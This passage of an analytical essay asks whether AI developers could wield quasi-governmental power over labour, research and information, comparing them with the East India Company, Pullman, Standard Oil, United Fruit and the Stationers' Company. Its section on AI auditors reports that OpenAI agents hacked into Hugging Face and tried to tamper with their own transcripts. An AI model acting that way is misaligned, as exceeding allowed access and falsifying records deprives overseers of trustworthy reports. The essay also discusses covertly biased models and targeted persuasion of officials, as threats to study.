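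Their eventual size also depends on competition. Employers pay people about $50 trillion a year, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a similar share of world output might go to AI labour once AI is better than people at the vast majority of tasks. AI companies would collect close to $50 trillion for the same work only if they could charge nearly what people do. With a rival charging a tenth of the human price, as in the contract example, they would collect $5 trillion, and if everybody's price fell to the leader's cost, they would collect $1 trillion. Customers would buy more at lower prices, so the real totals would be higher, but AI companies would still collect far more under a monopoly than in a competitive market.

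80,000 Hours also discusses a company that grows faster than the rest of the world until it owns nearly everything. To do that, the company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up much of what it gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Today's leaders are at 0.06% of world output, far below that starting point. A much smaller company could control the prices particular customers pay, as Standard Oil and the owners of company towns did.

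### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. They compared jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with jobs in which it can do few. They also compared workers within the same company, so that they wouldn't mistake one employer's bad year for an effect of AI.

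One study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs did much better. The study's August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

This fits the idea that AI competes first with beginners, who do more of the routine tasks and have less experience. It fits the simple version of the wage ceiling less well, because the original study found that employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people and hardly changed their pay. Companies may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries. Other explanations are also possible, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which may have hurt junior programmers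 everywhere. Comparing workers within the same company only partly corrects for this.

Most American companies say they still don't use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and by the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*. Because the figures count companies rather than workers, a two-person shop counts as much as Walmart. A company that tries a chatbot also counts the same as one that has replaced a department. The growth is fast, but nearly four in five companies are still outside the market that a sole seller would control.

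None of this shows one company deciding who works, because the studies measure AI from every developer together and many separate employers made the hiring decisions. Young programmers might have lost the same number of jobs if ten developers had been selling identical models at cost. Evidence of one company's control would be, for example, a change in pay or hiring across a whole trade after one developer raised its price or cut off access and employers could find no substitute.

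## Who would choose what gets researched, and what people are told?

The same chips can check contracts, search for drugs or try to prove theorems. When people do the research, a question gets studied only if some scientist is willing to spend months or years on it. If AI does the research, the question needs computing power instead, so whoever allocates the computing power decides what gets studied. A biologist who cares about a rare disease can work on it against her head of department's advice, but AI in a data centre works only on what the owner chooses.

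Scientists have never been free to study anything they like, because laboratories cost money. But the money comes from many universities, grant bodies and companies, and a scientist can take a rejected idea elsewhere. Suppose ten funders each have a 10% chance of accepting an unusual proposal, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 65%

With a single funder, the chance is 10%. Real funders consult many of the same experts and follow the same fashions, and if all ten always agreed, they'd be no better than one. A single company with very cheap research might also accept ideas that none of the ten could afford. It could then back more questions than the old system did, but anyone it turned down would have no other funder to ask.

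### What it costs to solve a problem

Some of the research is already cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions that an unreleased version of Astra found to ten problems. Mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed would cost roughly $2,000 at an older model's prices. The wording suggests $2,000 for all ten, or $200 each, but Willison (2026) took it to mean just under $2,000 each.

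Willison also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. In a later, larger test, a newer OpenAI model solved about one problem in eleven. If that rate had applied to the first ten, and each failure had cost as much as a success, each solution would have cost about $2,150 on the first reading or $21,500 on Willison's. Harder searches cost more, and Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens looking for weaknesses in cryptography.

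Many universities could afford these sums, but they can't buy time on a model that isn't for sale. If OpenAI sold its best internal model at $2,000 per attempt, a mathematics department with $1 million could try 500 problems of its own choosing. At present, a developer's power over the research agenda seems to come more from exclusive access than from the cost of computing.

### The 722 manuscripts

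On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. It had begun training the model only on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed solutions or major progress on 372. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models.

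One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems computers can't solve even approximately in a reasonable time. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

OpenAI chose these problems mostly to test its models and to compete, rather than because mathematicians wanted them solved next. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its tests because its models had outgrown the existing ones. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports OpenAI's own account that it spent millions of dollars in computing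 power on them only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

In the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, sixteen researchers had already warned that mathematical questions suited to AI might get priority, especially while university budgets are tight and working with technology companies is attractive (The Indian Express, *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*). After OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, 28 Fields Medal winners wrote in an open letter that using open problems as tests could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

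Still, although OpenAI chose which problems to attempt, most of the solved ones were long-standing questions that mathematicians in many places had posed over decades. thezvi says nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at coming up with conjectures, but expects that to change soon. If it does, the developer could choose from questions its own systems had written.

Outsiders could check much of the work, because a proof is valid or not regardless of who wrote it. Some proofs came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step. Hindustan Times counted Lean versions for 127 of the 372 problems, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later put the share at about 42% of the main results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These are few known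 errors for so many papers, but mathematicians may need years to read them all.

Mathematicians could check much less about how the model reached its results. OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results and didn't list the problems it failed to solve. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, which quotes him, also reports that the company didn't release its prompts or the computing time for each problem, though thezvi quotes a line from the prompt. A mathematician can therefore confirm that a theorem is true without learning how far ahead OpenAI is, which a government would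 need to know to judge the company's power.

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external board, but they instead formed an independent, unpaid group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. In it, AGMAI asked companies to disclose their prompts, costs, failures and how they chose the problems, and to pay for the work of understanding the results. OpenAI followed some of these recommendations and promised to fund conferences. But AGMAI's first request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use, and OpenAI still published results from such a test.

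AGMAI points out that it has no power over any company. *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, in The Indian Express, reports that AGMAI also warned of a two-tier system in which AI companies advance faster than everyone else. The same article quotes the Association for Human Mathematics as calling the release "a demonstration of power". The association's hostility is unsurprising, since its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies.

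By the earlier four-part test, OpenAI doesn't govern mathematicians, because it can't order them to do anything and they can carry on without it. But it can permanently change which problems are left to solve, and they have no say in that. OpenAI also looks far from having a monopoly. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported mathematical advances too, and a programmer quoted by thezvi says his agents had already solved some of the 372 problems with models on general sale. OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, which helps them choose their own questions, although the company still decides who gets which model and when.

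### Who found the enzyme system?

Findings in biology are harder to check than those in mathematics because somebody has to do the experiment. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating stretch of DNA beside an odd-looking enzyme gene, a pattern that resembles the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

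The agents used about 20,000 agent-hours on work that Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. They therefore got much less done per hour than the scientist would have, but they had an answer in a day. Anthropic chose the field and the type of enzyme, and the agents decided which leads to pursue.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its work but had shared key findings with Claude, which it had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists couldn't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a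 scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out that no evidence has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Two teams can easily find the same pattern in the same kind of data. But Mestre can't inspect Claude's training data, so he has to rely on what the company tells him. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, raised a similar suspicion about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but OpenAI denies the allegation. If scientists fear that the company that owns their AI assistant is also a competitor, they may stop sharing their best ideas with the assistant and lose much of its help.

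The finding is preliminary because nobody knows what the system does and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. A team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Researchers elsewhere were therefore reaching similar results, which is a reason to doubt that one company could already steer biological research.

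### Could one company choose better?

A private agenda isn't always worse for the public. Suppose a month of computing power could produce either a treatment for 50 million poor patients who can pay $2 each or an advertising tool worth $500 million to its buyers. Companies that care only about profit will build the advertising tool, whether there is one large company or a hundred small ones. The patients need a funder with a different aim, which could be a charity, a government or the owner of a very large AI company.

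Anthropic has announced a small programme of this kind, to look for drugs against neglected diseases that drug companies wouldn't pursue. R&D World reports that the programme is also meant to build Anthropic's experience and its credibility with the drug companies it sells to. Those motives wouldn't make a working treatment less valuable. But R&D World also reports that Anthropic hasn't said what it would do with a promising drug. Such a drug would be of little use to patients unless someone paid for clinical trials.

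One owner could also avoid some duplicated work. Mestre's group and Anthropic apparently spent time on the same enzymes without knowing of each other's work, while a single owner could pool the data at once. But rivals who have worked on the same thing are the people best able to find a mistake. A single owner with a wrong theory of a disease could assign a million AI researchers to pursue it, and nobody outside would have the means to show that another theory worked better.

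The research agenda also affects wages. A company might earn the same profit from a system that lets each nurse treat more patients as from one that replaces nurses, but nurses would much prefer the first. Both systems would probably appear if many companies were inventing things for hospitals, but a single company could decide which one hospitals got. The case for letting a private owner set the agenda therefore depends heavily on whether anyone else can still fund the options the owner rejects.

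### Fewer people inside the company

Automation could also concentrate influence inside the developer. Researchers are expensive, and at some point they may slow down work that AI does better. A company could replace them for these reasons, or keep them on the payroll while moving the important work elsewhere, without planning a power grab. The last people with a say would probably be senior research directors, executives and perhaps a few government officials.

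Today, dozens or hundreds of people may see the work behind a major model. If an executive wanted to train it to secretly favour the company, any of them might object or call a journalist. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 98% with 200 people and about 10% with five. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chances would differ, but a small group can keep a secret more easily and is easier to bribe or threaten.

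Staff currently act as a check on AI developers. An Anthropic researcher quit over safety on the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, and others have spoken anonymously to journalists. If AI replaces staff and also writes the logs and incident reports, boards, investors and auditors lose some of the information that staff used to supply.

A company with millions of AI workers could assign some of them to read every change to a model's code, which no human team has time to do, and report anything suspicious. Automation might even increase the number of people involved for a while, if each person's judgement becomes more valuable when AI does the rest of the work.

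However, the executive who controls the AI workers might also control the AI auditors, and an auditor that reports only to the chief executive can't hold that person to account. The auditors would also have to be reliable, and Chan and colleagues describe using AI for oversight as an unsolved problem. They note that the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. AI auditors could replace some of the scrutiny that staff now provide, but only if someone outside the chain of command chooses the auditors and receives their reports.

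### What people are told

A developer also influences what the public believes about research, because it writes the announcement. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after Anthropic announced its enzymes, although nobody had shown that the system could edit a gene. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's first press release seemed to omit. Buckmaster has accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit a collaborator who works for Anthropic, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. Outsiders could object in these cases because they knew the field well.

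An assistant that millions of people use has a wider influence. Search engines already determine which pages people see first, but an assistant often gives a single answer. If a hospital manager asks whether to switch to another AI supplier, the assistant can open with the savings or with the risk to patients. Every sentence can be true in both versions, and the manager may never learn that the answer could have been framed differently.

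The choice of assistant can affect which discoveries people are told are important. In an informal test, will depue, whom thezvi quotes, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to rank the discoveries of the last three years. Discoveries from OpenAI's release that day made up 81% of the GPT-6 Pro ranking he highlighted and 59% of Fable's top 100. This doesn't prove that either model favours its maker, since importance is a matter of judgement and one person ran the test once. But someone who asked only one assistant would have had no reason to suspect that the other would answer differently.

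Outsiders can look for a consistent bias by asking the assistant the same question many times with the company names swapped. If it always finds more fault with its developer's rivals, anyone can publish the result. Answers tailored to each user are harder to test, because the conversations are private and an auditor who poses as a user may get different treatment.

Biased answers from an AI assistant could swing a close election, but that is far short of control over public opinion. Suppose 40% of voters ask one company's assistant about an election, and it moves a net 2% of them from one candidate to the other. That shifts 0.8% of all voters and changes the margin by 1.6 percentage points, which would reverse a result of 50.5% to 49.5% but not one of 55% to 45%. The example assumes that nobody notices the bias, that the effect lasts until election day and that no other assistant pushes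 the other way.

An experiment in which AI changed volunteers' minds would not test most of these assumptions. Volunteers have agreed to the conversation, and they may not hear the other side's reply before the researchers measure their opinions. Outside the experiment, people talk to friends, watch the news and ignore most political messages. Even a very persuasive system has to get their attention first, and if a company used it on a whole country, millions of people would have a chance to catch the company doing so.

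Influencing a few officials would take much less. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as one way that people with secret access to a frontier system could threaten existing institutions. A company that wanted to stop a regulation might need to persuade one minister and three advisers, and it could prepare a different argument for each. If the advisers also used the company's assistant to check those arguments, they would need a nearly equal assistant from another company to find what was missing from its answers.

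## Have companies governed territory, workers or markets before?

The English East India Company collected taxes and fought wars. The Pullman company owned the town its workers lived in, Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining, and the United Fruit Company ran huge banana plantations in Central America. All four are famous because they became powerful, so they are better evidence of how a company's power works and ends than of how often a leading company gains such power.

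### The East India Company

In 1600 a royal charter gave a group of London merchants control of English trade with Asia and let them make laws and punish offenders. Later charters allowed them to raise their own army and make peace with non-Christian rulers (1661) and to mint coins (1677), as Srivastava (2022) recounts in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. The voyage took about five months each way, so the Crown could hardly have run the trade or defended it from London.

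Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argues that the East India Company was governing well before it won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal in 1757. Historians had long treated it as a business that became a government only after that victory. In a review of the book, Peers (2012) mentions that company officials in Madras declared who could carry an umbrella, and that by the late 1680s the company was at war with both Siam and the ruler of Bengal. Stern rejects the word "quasi-governmental" because he thinks the company was a political body in its own right (quoted in Whites Writing Whiteness, *The company-state and sovereignty*).

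Plassey still made the company far more powerful. Bengali bankers paid it more than £4 million to remove the province's ruler, according to the Lowy Institute's review of *The Anarchy* (2019), a history by William Dalrymple. LSE Review of Books (2020) adds that one of the ruler's generals betrayed him. In 1765 the weakened Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could now tax about 10 million people, twice the population of England. The company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax.

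Robert Clive, who had led the East India Company's troops at Plassey, told Parliament in 1769 that the company had an army of 50,000. By 1803 it had nearly 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army according to the Lowy Institute's review. By the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the Indian subcontinent, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*.

Parliament took most of a century to end the East India Company's rule in India. When the company needed a bailout in 1773, Parliament used the opportunity to create a governor-general for its Indian territories. An Act of 1784 put its rule under government commissioners and forbade it to pursue conquest. An 1813 Act opened most trade with India to other British merchants, and in 1833 the company stopped trading and became only an administrator. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the Crown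 took over the following year.

The government had reasons to treat the company leniently. At one time a tenth of its revenue came from customs duties on the company's imports, and men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in Parliament. Distance also made supervision hard, since a letter and its reply took ten months, and a war could start and end in that time. In 1782 Parliament called for the removal of Warren Hastings, the governor-general. The directors agreed in August, but by October his war was going better and they changed their minds. The ban on conquest didn't work well either, and the company was still fighting the Sikhs for territory in the 1840s.

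Srivastava read the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's directors and shareholders. After Plassey, they increasingly described their powers as rights of their own, rather than privileges that the Crown had lent them. When they petitioned Parliament in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but by the 1770s they mentioned only rights. Directors who are about to lose their powers will naturally use strong language, so this is weak evidence of what they believed. But they did have a legal argument, because the right to tax Bengal came from the Mughal emperor and it wasn't obvious that the British state could take it away.

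### Pullman

George Pullman's company built and ran railway sleeping cars. In the early 1880s it built a town for its workers south of Chicago, with brick houses, shops, a library and a church, and it owned all of them. Its power came from being the employer and landlord of the same people. It set the rents and the rules, and residents couldn't buy their homes. The economist Richard Ely visited in 1884 and called the arrangement "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism".

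About 12,000 people lived there in the early 1890s. When a depression began in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter on average but left rents unchanged. For example, a worker who earned $50 a month and paid $15 in rent would have had $35 left before a 25% cut and $22.50 after it, a drop of 36%.

The company said the two decisions were unrelated. Orders for new cars had dried up, it was building cars at a loss to keep men in work, and landlords don't usually lower the rent because a tenant earns less. But it also made a profit operating the cars it already owned, and it paid shareholders $2.88 million that year, more than the year before. A federal commission later found that its rents were 20 to 25% higher than those for similar housing nearby. Workers could live elsewhere, and many did, but tenants feared that moving out would cost them their jobs when other jobs were scarce.

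Workers at the Pullman Company went on strike in May 1894. In June the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, stopped handling trains with Pullman cars, which halted rail traffic through much of the country. A federal court ordered the union to end the boycott. President Cleveland sent troops to Chicago over the objections of the governor of Illinois, and the strike collapsed. The company had no soldiers and didn't need any as long as the federal government was willing to send troops.

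Four years later, in 1898, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that Pullman's charter allowed it to make railway cars but not to own a town, and ordered it to sell the property it didn't need for its business. The company kept its factory and its authority over its workers, but it could no longer be their landlord. The court needed no new law because it could rely on the charter that had created the company.

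### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Cleveland in 1870, when people used oil mainly to light lamps. By about 1880 the company controlled around 90% of American refining. Its power came partly from efficient refineries and partly from its deals with the railroads, which secretly refunded part of the freight charge in return for the promise of large, steady shipments.

These rebates could decide which refiners survived. If shipping a barrel costs $2 and Standard gets 50 cents back, an equally efficient rival without the rebate makes 50 cents less on every barrel. In 1872 Standard and a few other refiners agreed on a harsher scheme, in which the railroads would also have paid them part of what their competitors paid for freight. Oil producers protested, and the scheme collapsed before it took effect. By then, most of Cleveland's other refiners had sold out to Rockefeller.

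People who bought kerosene for their lamps fared much better. Its price fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in the mid-1880s, which shows that a company can decide who stays in an industry while its customers pay less. The fall doesn't show that a monopoly was better for customers than competition would have been, because crude oil also became cheaper and refining methods improved.

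Economists still disagree about how Standard gained its monopoly. In 1958 John McGee reviewed the record of the government's case against Standard and found little evidence for the traditional story that it sold below cost until its rivals gave up. He argued that buying a rival was usually cheaper than ruining it. In 1996 Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued that the railroads wanted to stop undercutting one another, and that Standard helped them by policing how they divided up the oil traffic. If Granitz and Klein are right, the railroads that supplied Standard's transport helped create its monopoly because it solved a problem of their own.

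Standard Oil got around its first serious legal defeat. In 1892 an Ohio court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners ran the whole group, but they later reorganised the group under New Jersey's more permissive laws. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the group's break-up into 34 independent companies, according to The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026). By then competition had reduced its share of refining to roughly 65%, partly because new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere supplied rivals with oil that Standard didn't control.

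### United Fruit

United Fruit got its power from land. In 1884 Costa Rica's government gave Minor Keith, an American contractor, a large tract of undeveloped land in exchange for finishing a railway. He planted bananas beside the tracks to feed his workers and found that he could export them. United Fruit grew out of that business in 1899. Until 1984 it was the only employer on its Costa Rican land, where it required its workers to live. It provided their houses, ran their hospitals and schools, and set their pay.

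The company held about 9% of Costa Rica's territory and in 1950 accounted for 58% of the country's exports, but it employed a small share of its workers. That share averaged 4.8% between 1912 and 1931 and 3.5% between 1946 and 1976, according to Méndez and Van Patten's *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"* (2022). Across Latin America, the company held 1.3 million hectares in 1930, about a quarter of the area of Costa Rica.

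United Fruit also influenced governments. In the early 1950s Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, took over much of the company's unused land and offered about $600,000 for it, the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded almost $16 million on the company's behalf. United Fruit lobbied hard against Árbenz in Washington, and in 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow him. Historians disagree about how much the lobbying mattered, since the US government also feared communism in the region. A clearer case of influence came out in 1975, when the company, by then called United Brands, admitted paying a Honduran official $1.25 million in return for a lower tax on bananas.

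The best evidence on how the company's workers lived comes from *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022), which found, surprisingly given that record, that the company raised living standards on its Costa Rican land and that the benefit lasted long after it left. The study used censuses from 1973 to 2011 to compare households within a few kilometres of either side of a stretch of the company's boundary. A 1904 law had redrawn that stretch to follow a river, except where the river would have cut through existing plots, so the land on the two sides was much the same.

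Income per person was about 9.6% higher on the company's side, and households were about 11 percentage points less likely to be below the poverty line. The difference disappeared when the line was moved two or four kilometres in either direction, which suggests that the company caused it. The river doesn't seem to be the explanation, since the results were similar for households on the "wrong" bank.

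The likely reason is that the company built better hospitals and schools than the state did. It spent more per person on them than the government, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and mostly only its workers and their families could use them. The company had a selfish reason to do this, because workers kept leaving, often to pick coffee, which paid well at harvest time. An earlier draft of the study, *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020), quotes a 1920s company report arguing that managers must "take an interest in our people if we may hope to retain their services".

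The draft also tested this idea and found that places where workers had better alternatives in 1973 were less poor in 2000 and 2011. In its model, the company made Costa Rica 2.9% better off, but would have made it 6% worse off if workers had been half as mobile. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions and may have changed before publication, so their direction is more reliable than their size. The published paper still finds that the company invested more when workers could move more easily.

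The study's data support Hale's point about outside options. Although the study covers only one country, it shows that a company can be the only employer for miles around and still have to treat people fairly well, as long as they can leave. That doesn't make United Fruit a good ruler, because even workers with a good hospital had no vote on how the company ran the place.

The company ended its rule in Costa Rica itself, without an order from a court or parliament. In the 1970s it suffered from hurricanes elsewhere, a tax on banana exports and the bribery scandal. It decided to concentrate on marketing and stopped growing bananas in Costa Rica in 1984.

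### How the four compare

The four-part test for quasi-governmental authority gives a different result for each company, and sometimes for different groups of people under the same company.

| | East India Company in Bengal | Pullman | Standard Oil | United Fruit in Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets binding terms | Met, for everyone in its territory | Met, for workers who rented from it | Partly: for refiners, much less for buyers of lamp oil | Met, for workers on its land |
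| No tolerable outside option | Mostly met: leaving meant giving up home and land | Partly: there were few other jobs during the depression | Met for many refiners, not for households | Mostly not met: workers could pick coffee |
| No appeal or vote | Met: Parliament could overrule the company, but Indians had no vote | Mostly met, until a court ordered the sale | Partly: courts could act, but took decades | Met on the plantation |
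| Can enforce its terms | Met: its own army and courts | Met: it could fire and evict | Met for refiners: it could undersell them and get cheaper freight | Met: it could fire workers and make them leave |

Only the East India Company had its own army and taxed the people it conquered, so it could fight and pay for a war without asking anyone in London. The other three relied on governments for force, and Pullman might have lost the strike if President Cleveland had not sent federal troops.

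The East India Company depended on the British state for its charter. Parliament could attach conditions each time the charter came up for renewal, and it eventually took away the company's trade and then its territory. Pullman lost its town after a court ruled that its charter didn't allow it to own one. An AI developer also needs a state to register it as a company, but modern company law usually lets a business do anything legal, so a court would be unlikely to find that the developer had gone beyond its permitted purpose.

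### What would carry over to an AI developer?

The clearest similarity is dependence. Pullman's tenants relied on one company for both work and housing, so losing the job could also mean losing the house. A hospital that used one developer's AI for diagnosis, billing and security would be in a similar position. It might be able to replace any one of these systems, but a dispute over the price of the billing system could put the other two at risk.

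Standard Oil's rebates may also have an equivalent in AI. AI developers need chips and data centres as refiners needed railroads, and a developer that buys far more than anyone else could ask its suppliers for lower prices or earlier deliveries. A rival with equally good researchers would then fall behind because its chips cost more or arrived later. By Granitz and Klein's argument, suppliers might agree to this if it made their own business steadier. But the few powerful companies that supply chips have good reason to keep several large customers, so that no single one can dictate terms.

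A company can also win over officials without an army. The East India Company's supporters bought seats in Parliament, and customs duties made the government reluctant to damage the company's trade. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees something similar starting now. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI data centres already accounted for a substantial share of American economic growth, and that this ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He cited as signs the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and the government's opposition to regulating AI. Amodei has favoured more regulation than most of his competitors, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he is also criticising an arrangement that could benefit his own company.

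Executives at an AI developer might also be unable to supervise their AI systems, as the East India Company's directors couldn't supervise Warren Hastings because news reached them months late. The executives would get their news at once, but if their systems did a year's research in a month, the executives would have to rely on summaries written by those same systems. They might approve decisions they didn't understand, much as the directors left the details of the 1784 reforms to their officials in India.

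### What would be different?

The companies of the past needed a lot of people, so they had to worry about what those people would do if treated badly. The East India Company's power depended on Indian soldiers and the Indian bankers who helped pay them, and a rebellion by those soldiers ended its rule. When Pullman's workers went on strike, railway workers elsewhere supported them by stopping trains across much of the country. United Fruit built schools because its workers kept leaving.

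A company that used AI for most of its work would depend much less on workers. This may be the most troubling difference, because the best outcome among the four cases depended on the company needing them. If United Fruit had owned machines that could pick bananas, it would have had little reason to build hospitals. An AI developer would still need customers, electricity and chips, and its customers and suppliers could refuse to deal with it. But these are mostly other companies, whose interests may have little to do with what displaced workers need.

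AI is also useful in far more industries than lamp oil or bananas. Standard Oil could ruin a refiner, but it couldn't do a law firm's work or design a drug. Railways served nearly every industry, but they couldn't use their trains to do their customers' work, such as growing wheat. An AI developer might be able to supply a business with AI and then use the same AI to replace it. On the other hand, United Fruit controlled land, and Standard Oil controlled refineries and pipelines that took years to copy, while rivals have so far matched new AI models within months.

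It is harder to judge how quickly an AI developer could gain or lose power. The East India Company existed for 165 years before it could tax Bengal, and then governed it for 93. Standard Oil kept most of the refining market for about 30 years before its break-up. Amodei thought in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without human help. If he is right, a developer could gain a large lead in capability in less time than the courts took to order the sale of Pullman's houses. A developer that rises very quickly could also fall quickly if rivals can copy its methods or its customers don't yet depend on it.

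Texas oil did more than the courts to weaken Standard Oil's control of the market before 1911, and a new source of cheap AI might weaken a dominant AI developer in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported in July that China seemed to be following the approach it had used in steel, where the state supports production on a huge scale and then pushes cheap supply into world markets. That would limit what any American developer could charge for ordinary work, but it wouldn't help much if the leader's best system could do things that no Chinese system could.

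### Richer than Rockefeller, weaker than Ford

Elon Musk's fortune already rivals Rockefeller's. Amodei puts Rockefeller's fortune at about 2% of US GDP, or about $600 billion today, and notes that Musk already had roughly $700 billion. The Economist estimates Rockefeller's peak at about 1.5%, which would be closer to $450 billion, and says that Musk may be richer, depending on how one calculates his wealth. But it attributes Musk's high position mostly to cars and rockets rather than AI, so his fortune is weak evidence of how powerful an AI developer is.

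The Economist also tried to measure power more broadly, by comparing the five leading figures in each of 11 waves of American technology since the railways. It looked at their companies' revenue, market value and workforce, their personal wealth, and how firmly they controlled their companies. Henry Ford came first, Jeff Bezos fourth, Musk eighth and Mark Zuckerberg eleventh. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google were all in the bottom half, because their companies employ few people and none of them has nearly as much control as Ford had. Ford's family owned his whole company after 1919, and by 1925 it employed about 0.15% of the American population.

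A small workforce is a poor reason to rank AI leaders lower, though. Ford's large workforce gave him power over his workers, including the power to send inspectors to their homes, but it also let them stop his factories by walking out. An AI developer that replaced 100,000 accountants might employ hardly anyone and still have far more influence over accountants' lives than most of their employers had. The Economist's measure would count that influence only through the developer's revenue and market value.

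Its point about control is stronger. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Amodei owns only a small part of Anthropic, and Hassabis has a boss. These limits make it harder for one person to use a developer's power as he likes, but they don't reduce the company's power. They can also change quickly. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

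## What happened when one company controlled communication or knowledge?

Some organisations have come closer to controlling what most people read or what scientists studied than the East India Company, Pullman, Standard Oil and United Fruit, which had little say in either. The Stationers' Company dominated English printing for more than a century. Western Union and the Associated Press carried most of America's telegraphed news after the Civil War. AT&T owned perhaps the best industrial laboratory in the world, and Google handles about nine in ten American web searches.

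### The Stationers' Company

The Stationers' Company was a London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. In 1557 Queen Mary gave it a charter under which nobody else could print anything for sale in England without royal permission. It had 97 members at the time, according to UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act*.

A member who wanted to print a book had to get a licence from the company's wardens and enter the book in the company's register. This gave him the exclusive right to print it for ever. Authors weren't members, so they couldn't hold this right even in their own work. The company's court fined printers who broke the rules, according to Deazley (2008) in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*. One historian he quotes says the court also had unruly apprentices whipped and strikers imprisoned. Members had to appeal to this court before they could take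 a trade dispute to any other. By the four-part test, the company came close to governing the people who made books.

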